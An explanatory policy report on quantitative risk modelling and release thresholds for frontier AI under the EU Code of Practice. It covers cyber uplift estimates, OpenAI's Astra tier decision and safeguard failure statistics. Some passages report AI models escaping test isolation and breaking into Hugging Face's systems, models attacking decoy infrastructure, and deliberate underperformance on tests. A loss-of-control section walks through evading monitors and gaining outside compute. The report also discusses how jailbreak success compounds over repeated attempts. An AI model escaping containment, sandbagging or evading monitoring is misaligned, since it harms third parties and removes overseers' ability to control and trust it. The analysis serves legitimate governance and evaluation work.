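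The human experts disagreed much more about quantities, such as the number of attackers or the damage per attack, than about probabilities. This is partly because a probability can't exceed 100 per cent, while the number of attackers has no upper limit. Their disagreement over quantities also grew with the difficulty of the benchmark task, so these estimates varied most for the most capable AI.

A wide range was not a reliable sign of a dissenting view either. Murray and colleagues checked whether experts gave wider ranges when their estimates were further from the group average, as they might if they took the other experts' views seriously. The correlation was 0.8 for some experts and close to zero for others. One expert estimated that AI would reduce a quantity to a third of its baseline value, apparently because they had overlooked the baseline.

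In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of late 2025 increased the expected harm, with the largest increase in phishing by amateurs. An AI that could solve every task in both benchmarks increased it further. AI did not consistently help weak attackers more than strong ones, or increase the number of attacks more than their quality.

Expected harm fell in two scenarios, espionage by states and ransomware attacks on large companies. Claude's explanation was that current AI tools would sometimes hinder skilled attackers. But Claude's ranges also tended to be narrower and more symmetrical than the baseline's, which lowers the average even if nothing else changes, so at least part of the fall is an artefact of the method.

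The sizes of the other effects are also doubtful. In the one scenario that both human experts and Claude assessed, their probabilities differed by 6 per cent on average, but Claude's estimates of quantities were up to 70 per cent lower. When the estimates are multiplied together, the increase in total risk based on the human experts' figures could be more than ten times as large as the increase based on Claude's. The researchers advise against using the numbers for decisions, and that seems right.

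The comparisons between steps are more useful. In the ransomware scenario with human estimates, gaining higher privileges was a bigger obstacle than spreading through the network for attackers without AI, but the order reversed for attackers using the AI of late 2025. A provider that kept testing privilege escalation would then be measuring the wrong step.

### Worms, pathogens and the power grid

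Halstead and Righetti (2026) took a simpler approach in *Assessing the Risk of AI-Enabled Computer Worms*, written for the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a non-profit research group. A worm is malicious software that spreads by itself. Their risk model has three parts: how capable different attackers are, how willing they are to release a worm that destroys data, and how much damage the worm would do.

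They identified the bottleneck as developing an "elite exploit", code that can take control of widely used software without any action by the user. There is unusually good historical evidence for this. In April 2017 a group called the Shadow Brokers leaked exploits that the US National Security Agency had developed. Within two months, attackers had completed the remaining steps and used the exploits in two worms, WannaCry and NotPetya, which caused about $1 billion and $10 billion in damage respectively by Halstead and Righetti's estimates.

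The risk model therefore starts from the result of a hypothetical uplift study instead of a benchmark score. Suppose access to AI enables a quarter of moderately skilled hackers to develop an elite exploit within three months of full-time work. If these hackers are the individual professionals in the survey, which estimated their number at 10,000 to 100,000 worldwide, then 2,500 to 25,000 people would gain the ability. The risk then depends heavily on how many of them would use it.

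Cybersecurity experts and superforecasters (people with an exceptional record of accurate predictions) estimated the effect in waves of 17 to 21 respondents, assuming that anyone could download the AI without safeguards. With this capability widely available, their median probability of a worm causing at least $10 billion in damage in 2026 roughly tripled. Median expected damage rose two- to fivefold, to tens of billions of dollars. Respondents disagreed widely about how willing states would be to launch such attacks and how capable mid-level attackers are.

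The median expert expected AI to reach this capability in 2031, and the median superforecaster in 2029. Within months, both dates looked too late because Anthropic's Claude Mythos was far better at developing exploits than earlier models. The conditional estimates have held up better because they concern what would happen if AI reached the capability, regardless of when.

There is less to report for biology. Murray and colleagues describe work by Righetti that also starts from a hypothetical study, in which AI adds ten percentage points to the share of science undergraduates who can synthesise a pathogen as complex as influenza. Righetti then estimates how much this would raise the probability of a lone attacker causing an epidemic. SaferAI is now applying its own method to chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. It may struggle to find experts, since fewer people know both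 biology and AI than know both cybersecurity and AI.

### Are the numbers worth having?

Even ransomware data are patchy, because victims often don't report attacks and few people record failed ones. There are no data for the worst scenarios. To count as catastrophic, a cyberattack on the US power grid would have to black out around 100 million people for about a week, according to GovAI's *Threat Modeling* page. That is roughly 10,000 times the disruption that any cyberattack on a grid has caused.

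Defenders of risk modelling reply that the individual steps may have a track record even if the whole chain has never happened. This is persuasive for a step such as breaking into an office network, but much less so for the part of the chain that makes the scenario unprecedented, where experts are guessing. To test whether a cybersecurity reviewer would notice bad numbers, Murray and colleagues falsified three of the twelve probabilities they gave him, along with the reasons for them, and he objected to all three. The result is encouraging, but it comes from one reviewer in a field with a lot of data, and spotting a planted error is easier than knowing the right value.

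A related worry is that numerical estimates can look more certain than they are. Halstead and Righetti accept this, and present their results as rough orders of magnitude with wide ranges. They argue that qualitative judgement is also prone to bias and makes it harder to see why people disagree. It is also hard to prove a provider wrong when it predicts only a "significant" increase in harm, whereas a provider that predicts a tenfold increase has to explain the difference if losses stay flat.

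The nuclear industry's experience is a good argument for publishing early risk models and letting others criticise them, but not for trusting their totals. In 1975 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission published WASH-1400, the first systematic calculation of reactor accident probabilities. Critics attacked it, and the commission partly rejected its findings in 1979. But WASH-1400 had also found that seemingly minor events contributed more to the risk than the catastrophic failures regulators had concentrated on, and the Three Mile Island accident that year began with such events. Reactor engineers, however, had a physical system with known components, and nobody modelling a criminal market has that.

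Wide ranges do not protect against a badly structured risk model. In the discussion beneath SaferAI's summary, one critic argued that multiplying the answers to narrow questions hides the largest uncertainty, which is whether the model includes everything important. The critic would rather ask experts directly how much damage they expect. SaferAI's researchers replied that experts find narrow questions easier, and that in some older studies people made better estimates when they broke a question down. They conceded that they had not compared the two approaches themselves.

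The weakness of a direct estimate is that a provider can't work out from it what to test, even if it is well judged. In a survey reported in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026), the median expert gave a 62 per cent probability that an AI-driven event would kill at least 50 people or cause $100 billion in damage by 2050, and the median superforecaster gave 70 per cent. Halstead and Righetti asked for both kinds of estimate and found broad agreement on the order of magnitude, which is a sensible check for others to copy.

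Rare disasters are another source of error. In the ransomware example, suppose 199 of the 200 successful attacks cost €100,000 each and the last one costs €30.1 million. The average is still €250,000. But an expert who pictures a typical attack will give a figure closer to €100,000, and the estimated total will fall from €50 million to €20 million. Murray and colleagues acknowledge that their method handles such cases poorly and recommend modelling them separately.

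### Adversaries who adapt, and pathways nobody listed

Attackers and defenders both respond to events, but most of these risk models assume that their behaviour stays the same. If higher profits drew another 100 gangs into the ransomware business, the €150 million would become €225 million. If companies then improved their defences until the chance of a break-in was back at 20 per cent, it would fall to €75 million. The original estimate could therefore be too low or too high. SaferAI's researchers agree that this is probably the biggest drawback of their approach. They could link the variables mathematically, but experts would then have to estimate the strength of each link, and poor estimates might make the result less accurate.

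The total leaves out any pathway that nobody thought of. Risk analysts sometimes add a "leak" term to allow for causes missing from the diagram, but Murray and colleagues set theirs to zero for simplicity. They also favoured attacks with historical precedents because new kinds would probably make up a small part of the risk over the following twelve months. That assumption is reasonable for one year but becomes weaker the longer a model stays on the market. Measure 3.2 of the Code partly addresses the problem of missing pathways by requiring open-ended testing for unexpected behaviour. If testers find behaviour that the risk model doesn't cover, the provider can add a branch for it.

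Adding up the risks from each scenario does not give the total risk, because SaferAI's nine models cover only a sample of cyberattacks, each narrow enough for an expert to picture. A provider could show that all nine risks are small and still miss a large risk from an attack outside the sample.

### Can loss of control be modelled this way?

Murray and colleagues believe their method also applies to loss of control, because it involves an actor, a sequence of steps and a measurable harm. But they note that this risk has no baseline, since nobody could lose control of an AI if AI didn't exist. An earlier SaferAI paper, *Mapping AI Benchmark Data to Quantitative Risk Estimates Through Expert Elicitation* (2025), describes loss-of-control scenarios as "by definition unprecedented". In the discussion of their later work, SaferAI's researchers said they were pursuing a very different and more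 qualitative approach for this risk.

Trying to fill in the ransomware formula shows why. The number of attackers has no obvious counterpart, because the actor might be thousands of copies of the same AI model. The number of attempts depends on the model's propensities and could be zero or very large. The steps are also closely connected, because if one model makes every attempt, whatever gets it past one safeguard may help it past the next. This is a more severe form of the problem with the skilled gangs.

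Suppose a provider stages 100 attempts by its model to evade monitoring, and the monitor catches 99. At that rate, the provider could expect to miss one real attempt every ten years if the model made ten a year, and 100 a year if it made 10,000. The test doesn't measure how often the model makes real attempts. The 99 per cent rate also applies to real attempts only if they resemble the staged ones, which is doubtful if the model can tell that it is being tested.

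Drawing the pathway is still useful because each step suggests an evaluation. In a simple fault tree for loss of control, the model acts against its instructions, the monitoring misses it, the model obtains computing power outside the provider's reach, and nobody can shut it down. A provider can learn a good deal from finding that its model can't obtain that computing power, but it can't yet combine the four steps into a credible annual probability. Measure 3.4 accepts estimates in words, so a signatory can report the measured success rates for individual steps and say that it has no reliable figure for how often the chain would begin.

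## Risk estimates, tiers and the line between acceptable and unacceptable

After estimating a risk, a signatory must decide whether the risk is low enough to release the model. Measure 3.4 of the Code covers the estimate, and Measures 4.1 and 4.2 cover the decision. The Code leaves most of the details of both to the provider.

### Words, matrices and numbers

Measure 3.4 of the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires an estimate of the probability and severity of harm but allows several formats. A provider can use a single word, such as "moderate" or "critical". It can place the risk in a matrix of probability and impact, using either words, such as "unlikely" and "high", or ranges of percentages and euros. It can also submit a probability distribution, such as the output of a Monte Carlo simulation.

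A risk matrix can hide large differences even when it contains numbers. If a provider places a cyberattack scenario in the cell for a 1 to 10 per cent chance per year of €1 billion to €10 billion in damage, the expected annual loss could be anywhere from €10 million (1 per cent of €1 billion) to €1 billion (10 per cent of €10 billion). Two providers whose risks differ a hundredfold could therefore report the same cell. Verbal labels are even less precise, because one company may call a risk "moderate" that another would call "high".

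A precise number can also mislead if it isn't clear what it counts. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) gives the example of a weather forecast of a 40 per cent chance of rain, which can mean more than one thing. A "1 per cent chance of serious harm" from a model is just as ambiguous. If it applies to each use, ten million uses would cause about 100,000 serious harms, but if it applies to each year on the market, the model would cause about one per century.

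The Act defines risk as the "combination" of probability and severity but has no rule for combining them. Multiplying them makes a 1-in-10,000 chance of 10,000 deaths equal to one certain death. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies that severity comes first, which would presumably make the small chance of 10,000 deaths the more serious risk. They discuss the Act's rules for AI systems, but the Code uses the same definition of risk for models.

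### Two tiers from OpenAI

Measure 4.1 requires a provider to define tiers for each of the four specified systemic risks. Besides capabilities and propensities, the tiers may include a risk estimate or another suitable metric. They must be measurable, and at least one must be a tier the model has not yet reached. For other risks, a provider can use a different kind of criterion if tiers are unsuitable.

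OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) uses two such tiers, High and Critical, for biological and chemical capabilities, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. According to OpenAI's announcement of this version, a model with High capability could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, while one with Critical capability could open up unprecedented ones. OpenAI left persuasion out, although the Code requires tiers for harmful manipulation.

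A model reaches the Critical tier for cybersecurity if it can find previously unknown flaws in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and develop working exploits of all severity levels without human intervention. It also reaches the tier if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from start to finish, given only a high-level goal.

On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached this tier. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra had. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100 per cent on ExploitBench, a benchmark for developing exploits from known vulnerabilities. Because the model might have seen those vulnerabilities in training, OpenAI also tested it on 20 newer ones in V8, the Chrome browser's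 JavaScript engine. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unreported flaws. In expert-led tests, it ran commands on a computer through a hardened browser and gained full control of a hardened operating system from an ordinary user account.

A second tester could accept all of these results and still disagree with the conclusion. The expert-led tests covered one browser and one operating system, which may not count as "many" systems. The results also mostly concern exploits, whereas the other route to the tier requires a complete attack. OpenAI was probably right to choose the cautious reading, but a less cautious one would also fit the wording.

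A tier that required working exploits for at least five of ten named systems, within 72 hours and a fixed computing budget, would leave much less room for disagreement. But it would quickly become outdated as the software changed, and a provider could be tempted to keep a model's score just below five.

OpenAI's High tier for AI self-improvement is harder to test. According to *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a model reaches this tier when its impact is equivalent to giving every OpenAI researcher a strong mid-career research engineer as an assistant. Testers might measure that impact differently, for example by counting completed experiments or working code. An outside tester would also need to observe OpenAI's researchers working with and without the model.

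Astra was rated Critical for cyber offence, which is the highest tier in the 2025 document, so OpenAI now needs a higher one if it uses the same tiers to comply with the Code. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was already rewriting the document in August.

### The argument for release

In the simplest case, a provider's justification for release has four steps:

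1. The model is below the tier.
2. Below the tier, the risk is acceptable.
3. The safety margin covers any errors in the tests and in what the provider expects to happen later.
4. Release is therefore acceptable.

Sampling error is usually the smallest problem with the claim that a model is below the tier. For the model that solved 40 of 100 hacking tasks, the 95 per cent confidence interval for its true success rate is about 31 to 50 per cent, well below a tier set at 60 per cent. But the interval covers only chance variation under the same test conditions, not the possibility that the model would score higher with better tools or that it deliberately underperformed.

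The provider makes a value judgement when it treats risk below the tier as acceptable. In the ransomware example, expected losses were €50 million a year when gangs got into 20 per cent of the networks they attacked. Suppose a provider sets its tier at the point where a model would raise that share to 40 per cent. Expected losses at the tier would be €100 million a year, so the provider would be treating almost €50 million a year in additional losses as acceptable. The companies that would bear those losses have no say in where the tier is set. The AI Office can challenge the provider's justification for its tiers, but the Code doesn't specify a level of harm to judge it against.

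Without a link to harm, the argument is circular, because the risk is acceptable only in the sense that it falls below a line the provider has called acceptable. Completing all the required documents does not solve this. METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published a template for a Framework that draws mainly on the Code, but warns in the introduction that it does not believe the template "reduces risks to acceptable levels".

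The safety margin has to allow for the chance that capabilities improve after the assessment, that the assessment is wrong, or that safeguards fail. The Code does not specify how large the margin should be, but it suggests that providers consider the "historical accuracy of similar assessments". Suppose a provider's last five models each gained between 5 and 20 percentage points on a hacking test in the year after release, as users found better ways to prompt them. A 20-point margin would have covered all five. If a tier started at 60%, the provider would then have to act as soon as a model scored 40%. Even with this margin, if the sixth model resembled the first five, it would have a one-in-six chance of gaining more than any of them.

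OpenAI applied a less numerical margin in August. It tightened security once it could no longer rule out the Critical tier, and paused internal work on Astra that did not meet the stricter requirements. This approach is sensible when the tier is vague, although another company could take much longer to decide that it "cannot rule out" the same tier.

Astra's release then required a different argument, because the model had crossed the tier. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) announced the release on 3 September, two days after the company confirmed the Critical rating. OpenAI argued that its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. They included training the model to refuse harmful requests, restricting access to its most advanced cyber capabilities and monitoring its reasoning. Constantin estimates that the new monitoring requires about 20 per cent extra computing.

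Measure 4.2 permits a provider to rely on added safeguards in this way. But *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* points out that the 2025 document had not specified the responses to the Critical tier. OpenAI therefore had to decide what the tier required while a valuable model was waiting for release. The tier did have some effect, since OpenAI delayed parts of Astra's development and release for several weeks. The commitment would have been stronger if OpenAI had published the required safeguards, and the tests they had to pass, before any model came near the tier.

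### What no failures can prove

Once a justification depends on safeguards, the important number is how often they fail. Suppose a provider runs 300 independent trials and sees no failures. If the true failure rate is p, the chance of that happening is (1 − p)^300. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^300 = 0.05, so p ≈ 0.0099, or about 1 per cent

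When a test finds no failures, dividing three by the number of trials gives an approximate upper bound on the failure rate. For 300 trials, the bound is about 1 per cent. The safeguard's true failure rate could be zero, but the test cannot rule out rates below about 1 per cent with the usual level of confidence. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the bound to about 1.6 per cent.

| Independent trials with no failures | 95% upper bound | Failures this would allow in ten million uses |
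|---|---|---|
| 30 | 9.5% | 950,000 |
| 300 | 1% | 100,000 |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 10,000 |
| 3,000,000 | 0.0001% | 10 |

The last column assumes that all ten million uses resemble the trials. If the trials tested requests for attack code, and only one use in 10,000 is such a request, only 1,000 uses would be relevant and the bound from 300 trials would allow up to about ten failures. A provider therefore needs to know how people use its model as well as how the model performs in tests.

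The trials also have to be independent. If a provider runs 30 prompts ten times each, and the model tends to respond to the same prompt in the same way, the 300 trials may provide little more information than 30 independent ones. The upper bound would then be closer to 10 per cent than to 1 per cent.

OpenAI's results show why the number of trials matters. In July 2026, its models escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI then built a test with decoy targets to see whether a model would attack the surrounding infrastructure instead of solving its assigned task. The earlier model GPT-5.6 Sol tried to do so in 56 per cent of tests, and Astra never did. That is an improvement, but the announcement doesn't give the number of tests. The upper bound on Astra's rate would be about 6 per cent after 50 tests and 0.3 per cent after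 1,000.

Hostile users violate the assumptions more seriously, because they do not choose their prompts at random and they keep trying until something works. Astra refused 91.5 per cent of requests on OpenAI's set of cyber jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's refusals), up from 59 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5 per cent chance of getting past the refusals, someone who tried 20 times would have an 83 per cent chance of getting past them at least once. This is not the chance of a successful attack, because OpenAI has other protections, such as classifiers that look for cyber abuse.

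Attackers can also share what they find. If one in a million prompts defeats a safeguard, a provider that tests 300 random prompts will almost certainly find nothing, but an attacker who tests five million automatically has a better than 99 per cent chance of finding at least one that works. If the attacker posts it online, the safeguard could fail almost every time for anyone who copies it, until the provider fixes the problem. A useful test of a safeguard against misuse would therefore specify how much skill, time and money the attackers had, and report how long they took to succeed.

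### A certificate for a failure rate

*Bounding the Black Box* (Levy and Perl, 2026) proposes a way to turn failure rates into a legal test. A public authority would first choose an acceptable failure probability, δ, and a range of input variations, ε, within which the system must keep working. A statistical test would then give an upper bound on the system's failure rate, and the system would pass only if that bound did not exceed δ.

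They take the idea from aviation, where the acceptable probability of failure for a critical function such as flight control is one in a billion per hour. They also compare δ to a speed limit, which society sets knowing that some people will still die in accidents. Variations in wording matter because, according to research they cite, small changes to a prompt's format can make leading language models switch between refusing and complying with harmful requests 5 to 20 per cent of the time.

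The calculation uses two existing tools, RoMA and gRoMA, which need only a system's inputs and outputs. For an image classifier that detects pedestrians, it works as follows:

1. gRoMA picks a random set of pedestrian images that the classifier has identified correctly.
2. RoMA makes many slightly altered copies of each image, for example with added glare.
3. For each copy, RoMA records the classifier's highest confidence in a wrong answer.
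4. RoMA checks whether these scores follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, and tries to transform them if they do not.
5. It uses the curve to calculate the probability of a score high enough to count as a failure.
6. gRoMA averages the probabilities for all the images and adds a margin of error.

RoMA has performed well where researchers could check it. On small aircraft collision-avoidance networks of 300 neurons, its estimates were within 1 per cent of the exact answer and took less than 16 minutes, while the exact method took hours. Language models are more difficult because their scores often aren't normally distributed when the input contains random typing errors. In one comparison, the estimates were still within 0.17 percentage points of the truth, but Levy and Perl accept that the formal guarantee no longer applies. They would then narrow the range of inputs or check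 every possible input, though checking every input is rarely practical.

Their main example is an automatic braking system with a target of one failure in a billion. It is a proof of concept and not a test of a real system, and the arithmetic shows how far away a real certificate would be. They calculate the margin of error with Hoeffding's inequality, a general formula for how far an average from a sample can differ from the true average. For a margin t and a 99 per cent confidence level, the number of images needed is:

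n = ln(100) ÷ (2t²)

If t is one in a billion, the sample size n is about 2.3 × 10^18 images. A computer that processed a billion images a second would need more than 70 years to get through them. Levy and Perl see an advantage in developers being able to calculate the sample size in advance, but they do not report that number for their own example.

The bell curve is also least reliable in its far tail, which the method depends on most. A one-in-a-billion event lies about six standard deviations from the mean, while the most extreme of 1,000 samples typically lies little more than three away. A good fit in the observed range is therefore weak evidence that the curve holds further out. gRoMA also tests only images that the system initially classified correctly, so if the system misses one pedestrian in 100 even in perfect conditions, the certified rate excludes those misses.

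The method's biggest limitation for general-purpose models is that it covers random variation but not deliberate attacks. It could help measure how reliably a model follows a safety instruction when ordinary users phrase things differently, but could not certify that a determined attacker will fail to get help with a weapon. The more useful part of the proposal for Article 55 is that someone other than the provider publicly sets the limit before the test begins.

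### Should the law set a number?

Levy and Perl argue that no major framework for AI specifies acceptable risk in measurable terms, and they are right about the EU texts. *Global AI Governance Overview* (Kyrychenko, Mudryi and Chaklosh, 2026) reviews more than 40 regulatory documents and reaches a similar conclusion. It finds detailed requirements for the structure of risk assessments but too little guidance on how to carry them out. This gap may have led Kyrychenko and colleagues to misread the Code's "trigger points", the moments at which a provider runs extra tests. They describe these as thresholds for computing power, but a provider can also define them by time, development stage or user access.

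Numerical limits, like numerical estimates, make it easier to prove a provider wrong, for instance when a certificate sets a limit of one failure in 1,000 and another tester finds 20 in 1,000.

One objection is that some harms cannot be measured on a scale. Gasiola and colleagues cite legal scholars who consider it contradictory to measure the value of a fundamental right, such as dignity or a fair trial. But Gasiola and colleagues think numbers can play a part if the method also weighs rights against a system's purpose and the burden of regulation. They stress that choosing the method is a political decision. If providers make that decision, they could engage in "risk hacking" by picking the calculation that puts their product in a lower category.

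Levy and Perl would agree with that. They want a public authority to set δ through public deliberation because engineering cannot determine how many failures people should tolerate. The harder disagreement is about whether anyone can yet measure risk well enough for a legal limit to work. The Code's recitals invoke the precautionary principle for risks where scientific data are too poor for a complete assessment.

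A numerical legal limit on total harm would be premature. In SaferAI's study of ransomware, the increase in risk could differ more than tenfold depending on whether the estimates came from human experts or an AI model. If the limit were €100 million a year, a provider with estimates of €30 million and €300 million could comply by submitting the lower one.

Numerical requirements are more realistic for things that testers can count. The AI Office could, for example, ask that a safeguard withstand a specified team of attackers for a specified number of hours, or that a monitor catch a minimum share of staged attempts to escape a test environment. Somebody would still have to decide how strict to make these requirements, but providers and outside testers could then check against the same standard.

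### What happens after release

Later events can show that a risk estimate made before release was wrong. Measure 3.5 requires providers to monitor their models on the market for signs that a risk is no longer acceptable. Suggested methods include collecting user feedback, paying people to report flaws and watching for the model's involvement in known malware.

Suppose a provider estimates that its model will contribute to a serious incident once every ten years, and one occurs within six months. If the estimate was right, the chance of an incident that soon was about 5 per cent, so the provider should suspect that the estimate was too low. A period without incidents is less informative, because even if the true rate were two a year, there would still be a 14 per cent chance of a year with none.

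Near misses can provide evidence sooner because they are more common than serious incidents. The Code defines a near miss as a situation where a serious incident could have happened but did not. If there were 50 near misses for every serious incident, ten near misses in a year would suggest one serious incident every five years. Nobody knows this ratio for AI, and it may differ between models, but a sharp rise in near misses would still be a warning.

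The reporting rules could make more use of near misses. Near misses are among the grounds for updating a Framework or a Model Report, and a provider reporting a serious incident must include any relevant pattern of them. But a near miss on its own has no reporting deadline.

According to OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II*, its models got around the controls meant to isolate them in July 2026, while running with reduced safeguards during internal cybersecurity evaluations. They compromised parts of OpenAI's research infrastructure and Hugging Face's systems, although nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. OpenAI informed the AI Office of the incident. Bastians and Herbosch (2026) conclude in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that it was reportable under the AI Act but that future incidents may not be.

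The case for reporting is strong under the Code. Its five-day deadline for serious cybersecurity breaches applies to cyberattacks, and its reporting commitment covers a model's entire lifecycle, including the internal test in which this happened. The Act is less clear because its definition of a serious incident, in Article 3(49), includes the other harms for which the Code sets deadlines but does not mention cybersecurity breaches. The Code's glossary gives the Act's definitions priority, so a provider could argue that a break-in that caused no serious harm was not a serious incident.

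If OpenAI had stopped its models just before they reached Hugging Face, the failure of its controls would have been almost as informative, but it might have counted only as a near miss. The AI Office might then have learned of it much later, through an updated Model Report, or not at all if OpenAI judged that its original justification still held.

The actual incident did change OpenAI's assessment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* cites both the incident and Astra's possible Critical rating as signs of growing risk. The company paused some training for two weeks to strengthen its controls. It also maintains, based on retrospective tests, that the safeguards on its public products at the time would have prevented the incident. Even if so, those safeguards were not protecting Hugging Face during the internal test, and a risk estimate that begins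 at release would have missed this pathway.

### Sharing forecasts

Each Framework must also include a forecast of when the provider will next cross a tier. Under Measure 1.1, the forecast can be a range of dates or a probability distribution, and the provider must explain its assumptions. The forecast may also draw on surveys and aggregate forecasts produced with other providers.

Pooling forecasts could correct for one company's blind spots or its interest in predicting a late date. It would also make accuracy easier to compare. One common measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Lower scores are better. If a provider gives a 20 per cent chance of crossing a tier within a year and then crosses it, its score is (1 − 0.2)² = 0.64. A pooled forecast of 50 per cent would have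 scored 0.25. After several years, these scores would show how far to trust each provider's forecasts and could help the AI Office judge whether the provider's safety margins are large enough.

The forecasts would have to be about the same event. It would make little sense to average a 30 per cent chance of reaching OpenAI's Critical tier with a 60 per cent chance of reaching another company's differently worded tier. Providers could instead all forecast when any model will pass a particular test. They may be reluctant to reveal their development plans to competitors, but they could send their forecasts confidentially to a third party that publishes only the combined result.

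A pooled forecast can still be wrong if everyone makes the same mistake. For example, both the experts and the superforecasters in Halstead and Righetti's survey seem to have underestimated how soon AI could help hackers develop elite exploits.

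## What makes a test result valid evidence

A provider needs reliable test results to decide whether a model has crossed a tier. For a full risk assessment, Appendix 3.1 of the *Code of Practice* requires evaluations of "high scientific and technical rigour", meaning that they have internal validity, external validity and reproducibility. The Code's glossary defines these qualities and gives examples of how to show each one, but a provider can show them in other ways instead.

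### Internal validity

An evaluation has internal validity if its results are as accurate as possible in the test setting and free from flaws of method that could undermine them. This quality concerns only the test itself. A well-run quiz on chess openings has it, even if somebody then uses the score to judge hacking skill. The Code's signs of internal validity include:

- large enough samples, with measures of statistical significance and power (the chance of detecting an effect that really exists);
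- disclosed test settings, control of other factors that could explain the result, and repeated runs under different conditions;
- keeping test questions out of the training data, for example with canary strings, which are unique pieces of text that help developers find and exclude test files;
- close reading of what the model did, and human graders who don't know which answers they are meant to favour, or whose rate of agreement the provider reports;
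- techniques that measure or reduce the model's ability to evade oversight.

A single run of a question set can fail this standard. *GPAI Evaluations Standards Taskforce* (Paskov, Berglund et al., 2024), a working paper mainly from the research organisation RAND, cites an experiment with GPQA, a set of very hard science questions. Scores varied noticeably across ten runs with the same questions and style of prompt. A provider that ran such a test only once could not tell whether a small gain over its previous model was a real improvement or chance.

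### External validity

A test result has external validity if it is a good guide to how the model behaves outside the test. Under the Code, a provider may show this by documenting the test environment, how varied it is, and how it differs from the real world.

Paskov and colleagues give Meta's safety testing of Llama 3 as an example of a test that lacks external validity. Meta measured how often the model complied with requests for harmful content. But anyone could download Llama 3 and cheaply remove its safeguards through further training, known as fine-tuning. Meta's figures may have been accurate for the model as released, but they were a poor guide to how it would behave after someone intent on misuse had removed its safeguards.

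The Code's signs are weakest for judging whether a test result carries over to the real world. A provider can document every difference between its test and real-world conditions, and the result may still not hold there.

### Reproducibility and portability

An evaluation is reproducible if other people can get consistent results with the same data, code, techniques and conditions. Signs of reproducibility include peer review, successful repetition by third parties, use of public interfaces and tools, and secure release of the test's data, code and documentation to the AI Office.

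A hacking score published without stating how much computation the model was allowed fails this standard, because a second tester would have to guess the limit. Not all organisations report such limits, according to *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI also reported that when several countries' institutes tested AI agents together in 2025, they concentrated on method because earlier joint exercises had shown that "small methodological changes can have a large impact on testing outcomes".

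Paskov and colleagues propose portability as a fourth quality. A test is portable if different organisations can run it easily on their own equipment. A test that works only on the provider's computers could be fully reproducible there but of little use to the AI Office. Paskov and colleagues name AISI's Inspect, a free software platform for running evaluations, as a starting point.

The Code, published the following year, has the other three qualities, with the same names and similar definitions. It also includes many of the practices Paskov and colleagues suggested, such as statistical power, disclosure of test settings, checks for leaked test data, strong elicitation and secure release of code. It does not require portability, although its preference for public interfaces, standards and tools encourages it. Their main proposal was a standing EU taskforce of independent researchers to keep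 evaluation standards up to date, but a code of company commitments could not have set one up.

### Elicitation: how hard the tester tried

Appendix 3.2 requires at least state-of-the-art elicitation to reduce the risk that a test understates what a model can do. Elicitation techniques include better prompts, more computing time, fine-tuning and scaffolding, which is software that gives a model tools, memory and a way to work through a long task.

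The Code sets two minimum conditions. The provider must match the elicitation skill of the people who would misuse the model in the relevant scenario, and it must test the model in the setting where it is expected to be used. If companies plan to build the model into a programming assistant that can run commands, the testers must let it run commands too. Even if the scenario involves an amateur, the provider can't justify a low score that results from amateurish prompts, because the general state-of-the-art standard also applies.

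The best published figures on elicitation are about how much computing a model gets during a test. AISI and the security company Irregular gave models far larger token budgets than usual on their private hacking tasks, and AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt. Models solved about 8 per cent of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Each doubling of the budget raised the success rate by roughly the same number of percentage points.

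AISI's *More compute, more capability* measures the effect of a larger token budget on a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes 80 per cent of the time. For the most advanced models, raising the budget from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens increased the estimated horizon on hacking tasks from about 2 hours to 14. AISI thinks one simulated attack would take a human expert about 20 hours, and no model could finish it with a budget below 30 million tokens.

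These budgets are affordable. AISI's runs with the 50-million limit cost about $10 on average, so running 100 tasks ten times each would cost around $10,000. However, the gains did not come from computing alone. AISI also gave the models a tool to track their earlier work, and could not say exactly how much of the improvement came from this scaffolding. More computing also doesn't help on every task. On a health benchmark, every model levelled off within its usual budget. AISI found the largest gains where a model can check its own work, for example by running code. A provider testing advice on laboratory work, which the model can't try out for itself, may therefore gain less from a larger budget.

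Newer models make better use of large budgets than older ones do, which creates a problem for one of the Code's exemptions. A provider can skip independent external evaluation if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. One condition is that the new model scores no higher on light-weight benchmarks, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk. Suppose two models each solve 40 of 100 tasks on a small budget, but on a large one the older model solves 45 and the newer one 60. The light-weight test would show no difference between them. The Code's other conditions, such as a wide safety margin for measurement error, might account for the difference, but only if the provider suspects it exists.

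### Why a low score is weak evidence

If a model breaks into a server during a fair test, that shows it can break into that server, but a failure may have causes other than a lack of ability. AISI looked for such causes in 6,390 transcripts from its automated safety tests and found refusals and faults in tool use, among other problems.

The model in the earlier examples solves 40 of 100 hacking tasks, and the critical tier is set at 60. Suppose the testers read the 60 failed transcripts and find that the model refused 10 tasks, a broken tool spoiled 8, and 12 runs hit the token limit while the model was still making progress. Only the other 30 failures are good evidence of the model's ability. With those problems fixed, the model could score anywhere from 40 to 70, so the provider can't yet say whether it is below the critical tier.

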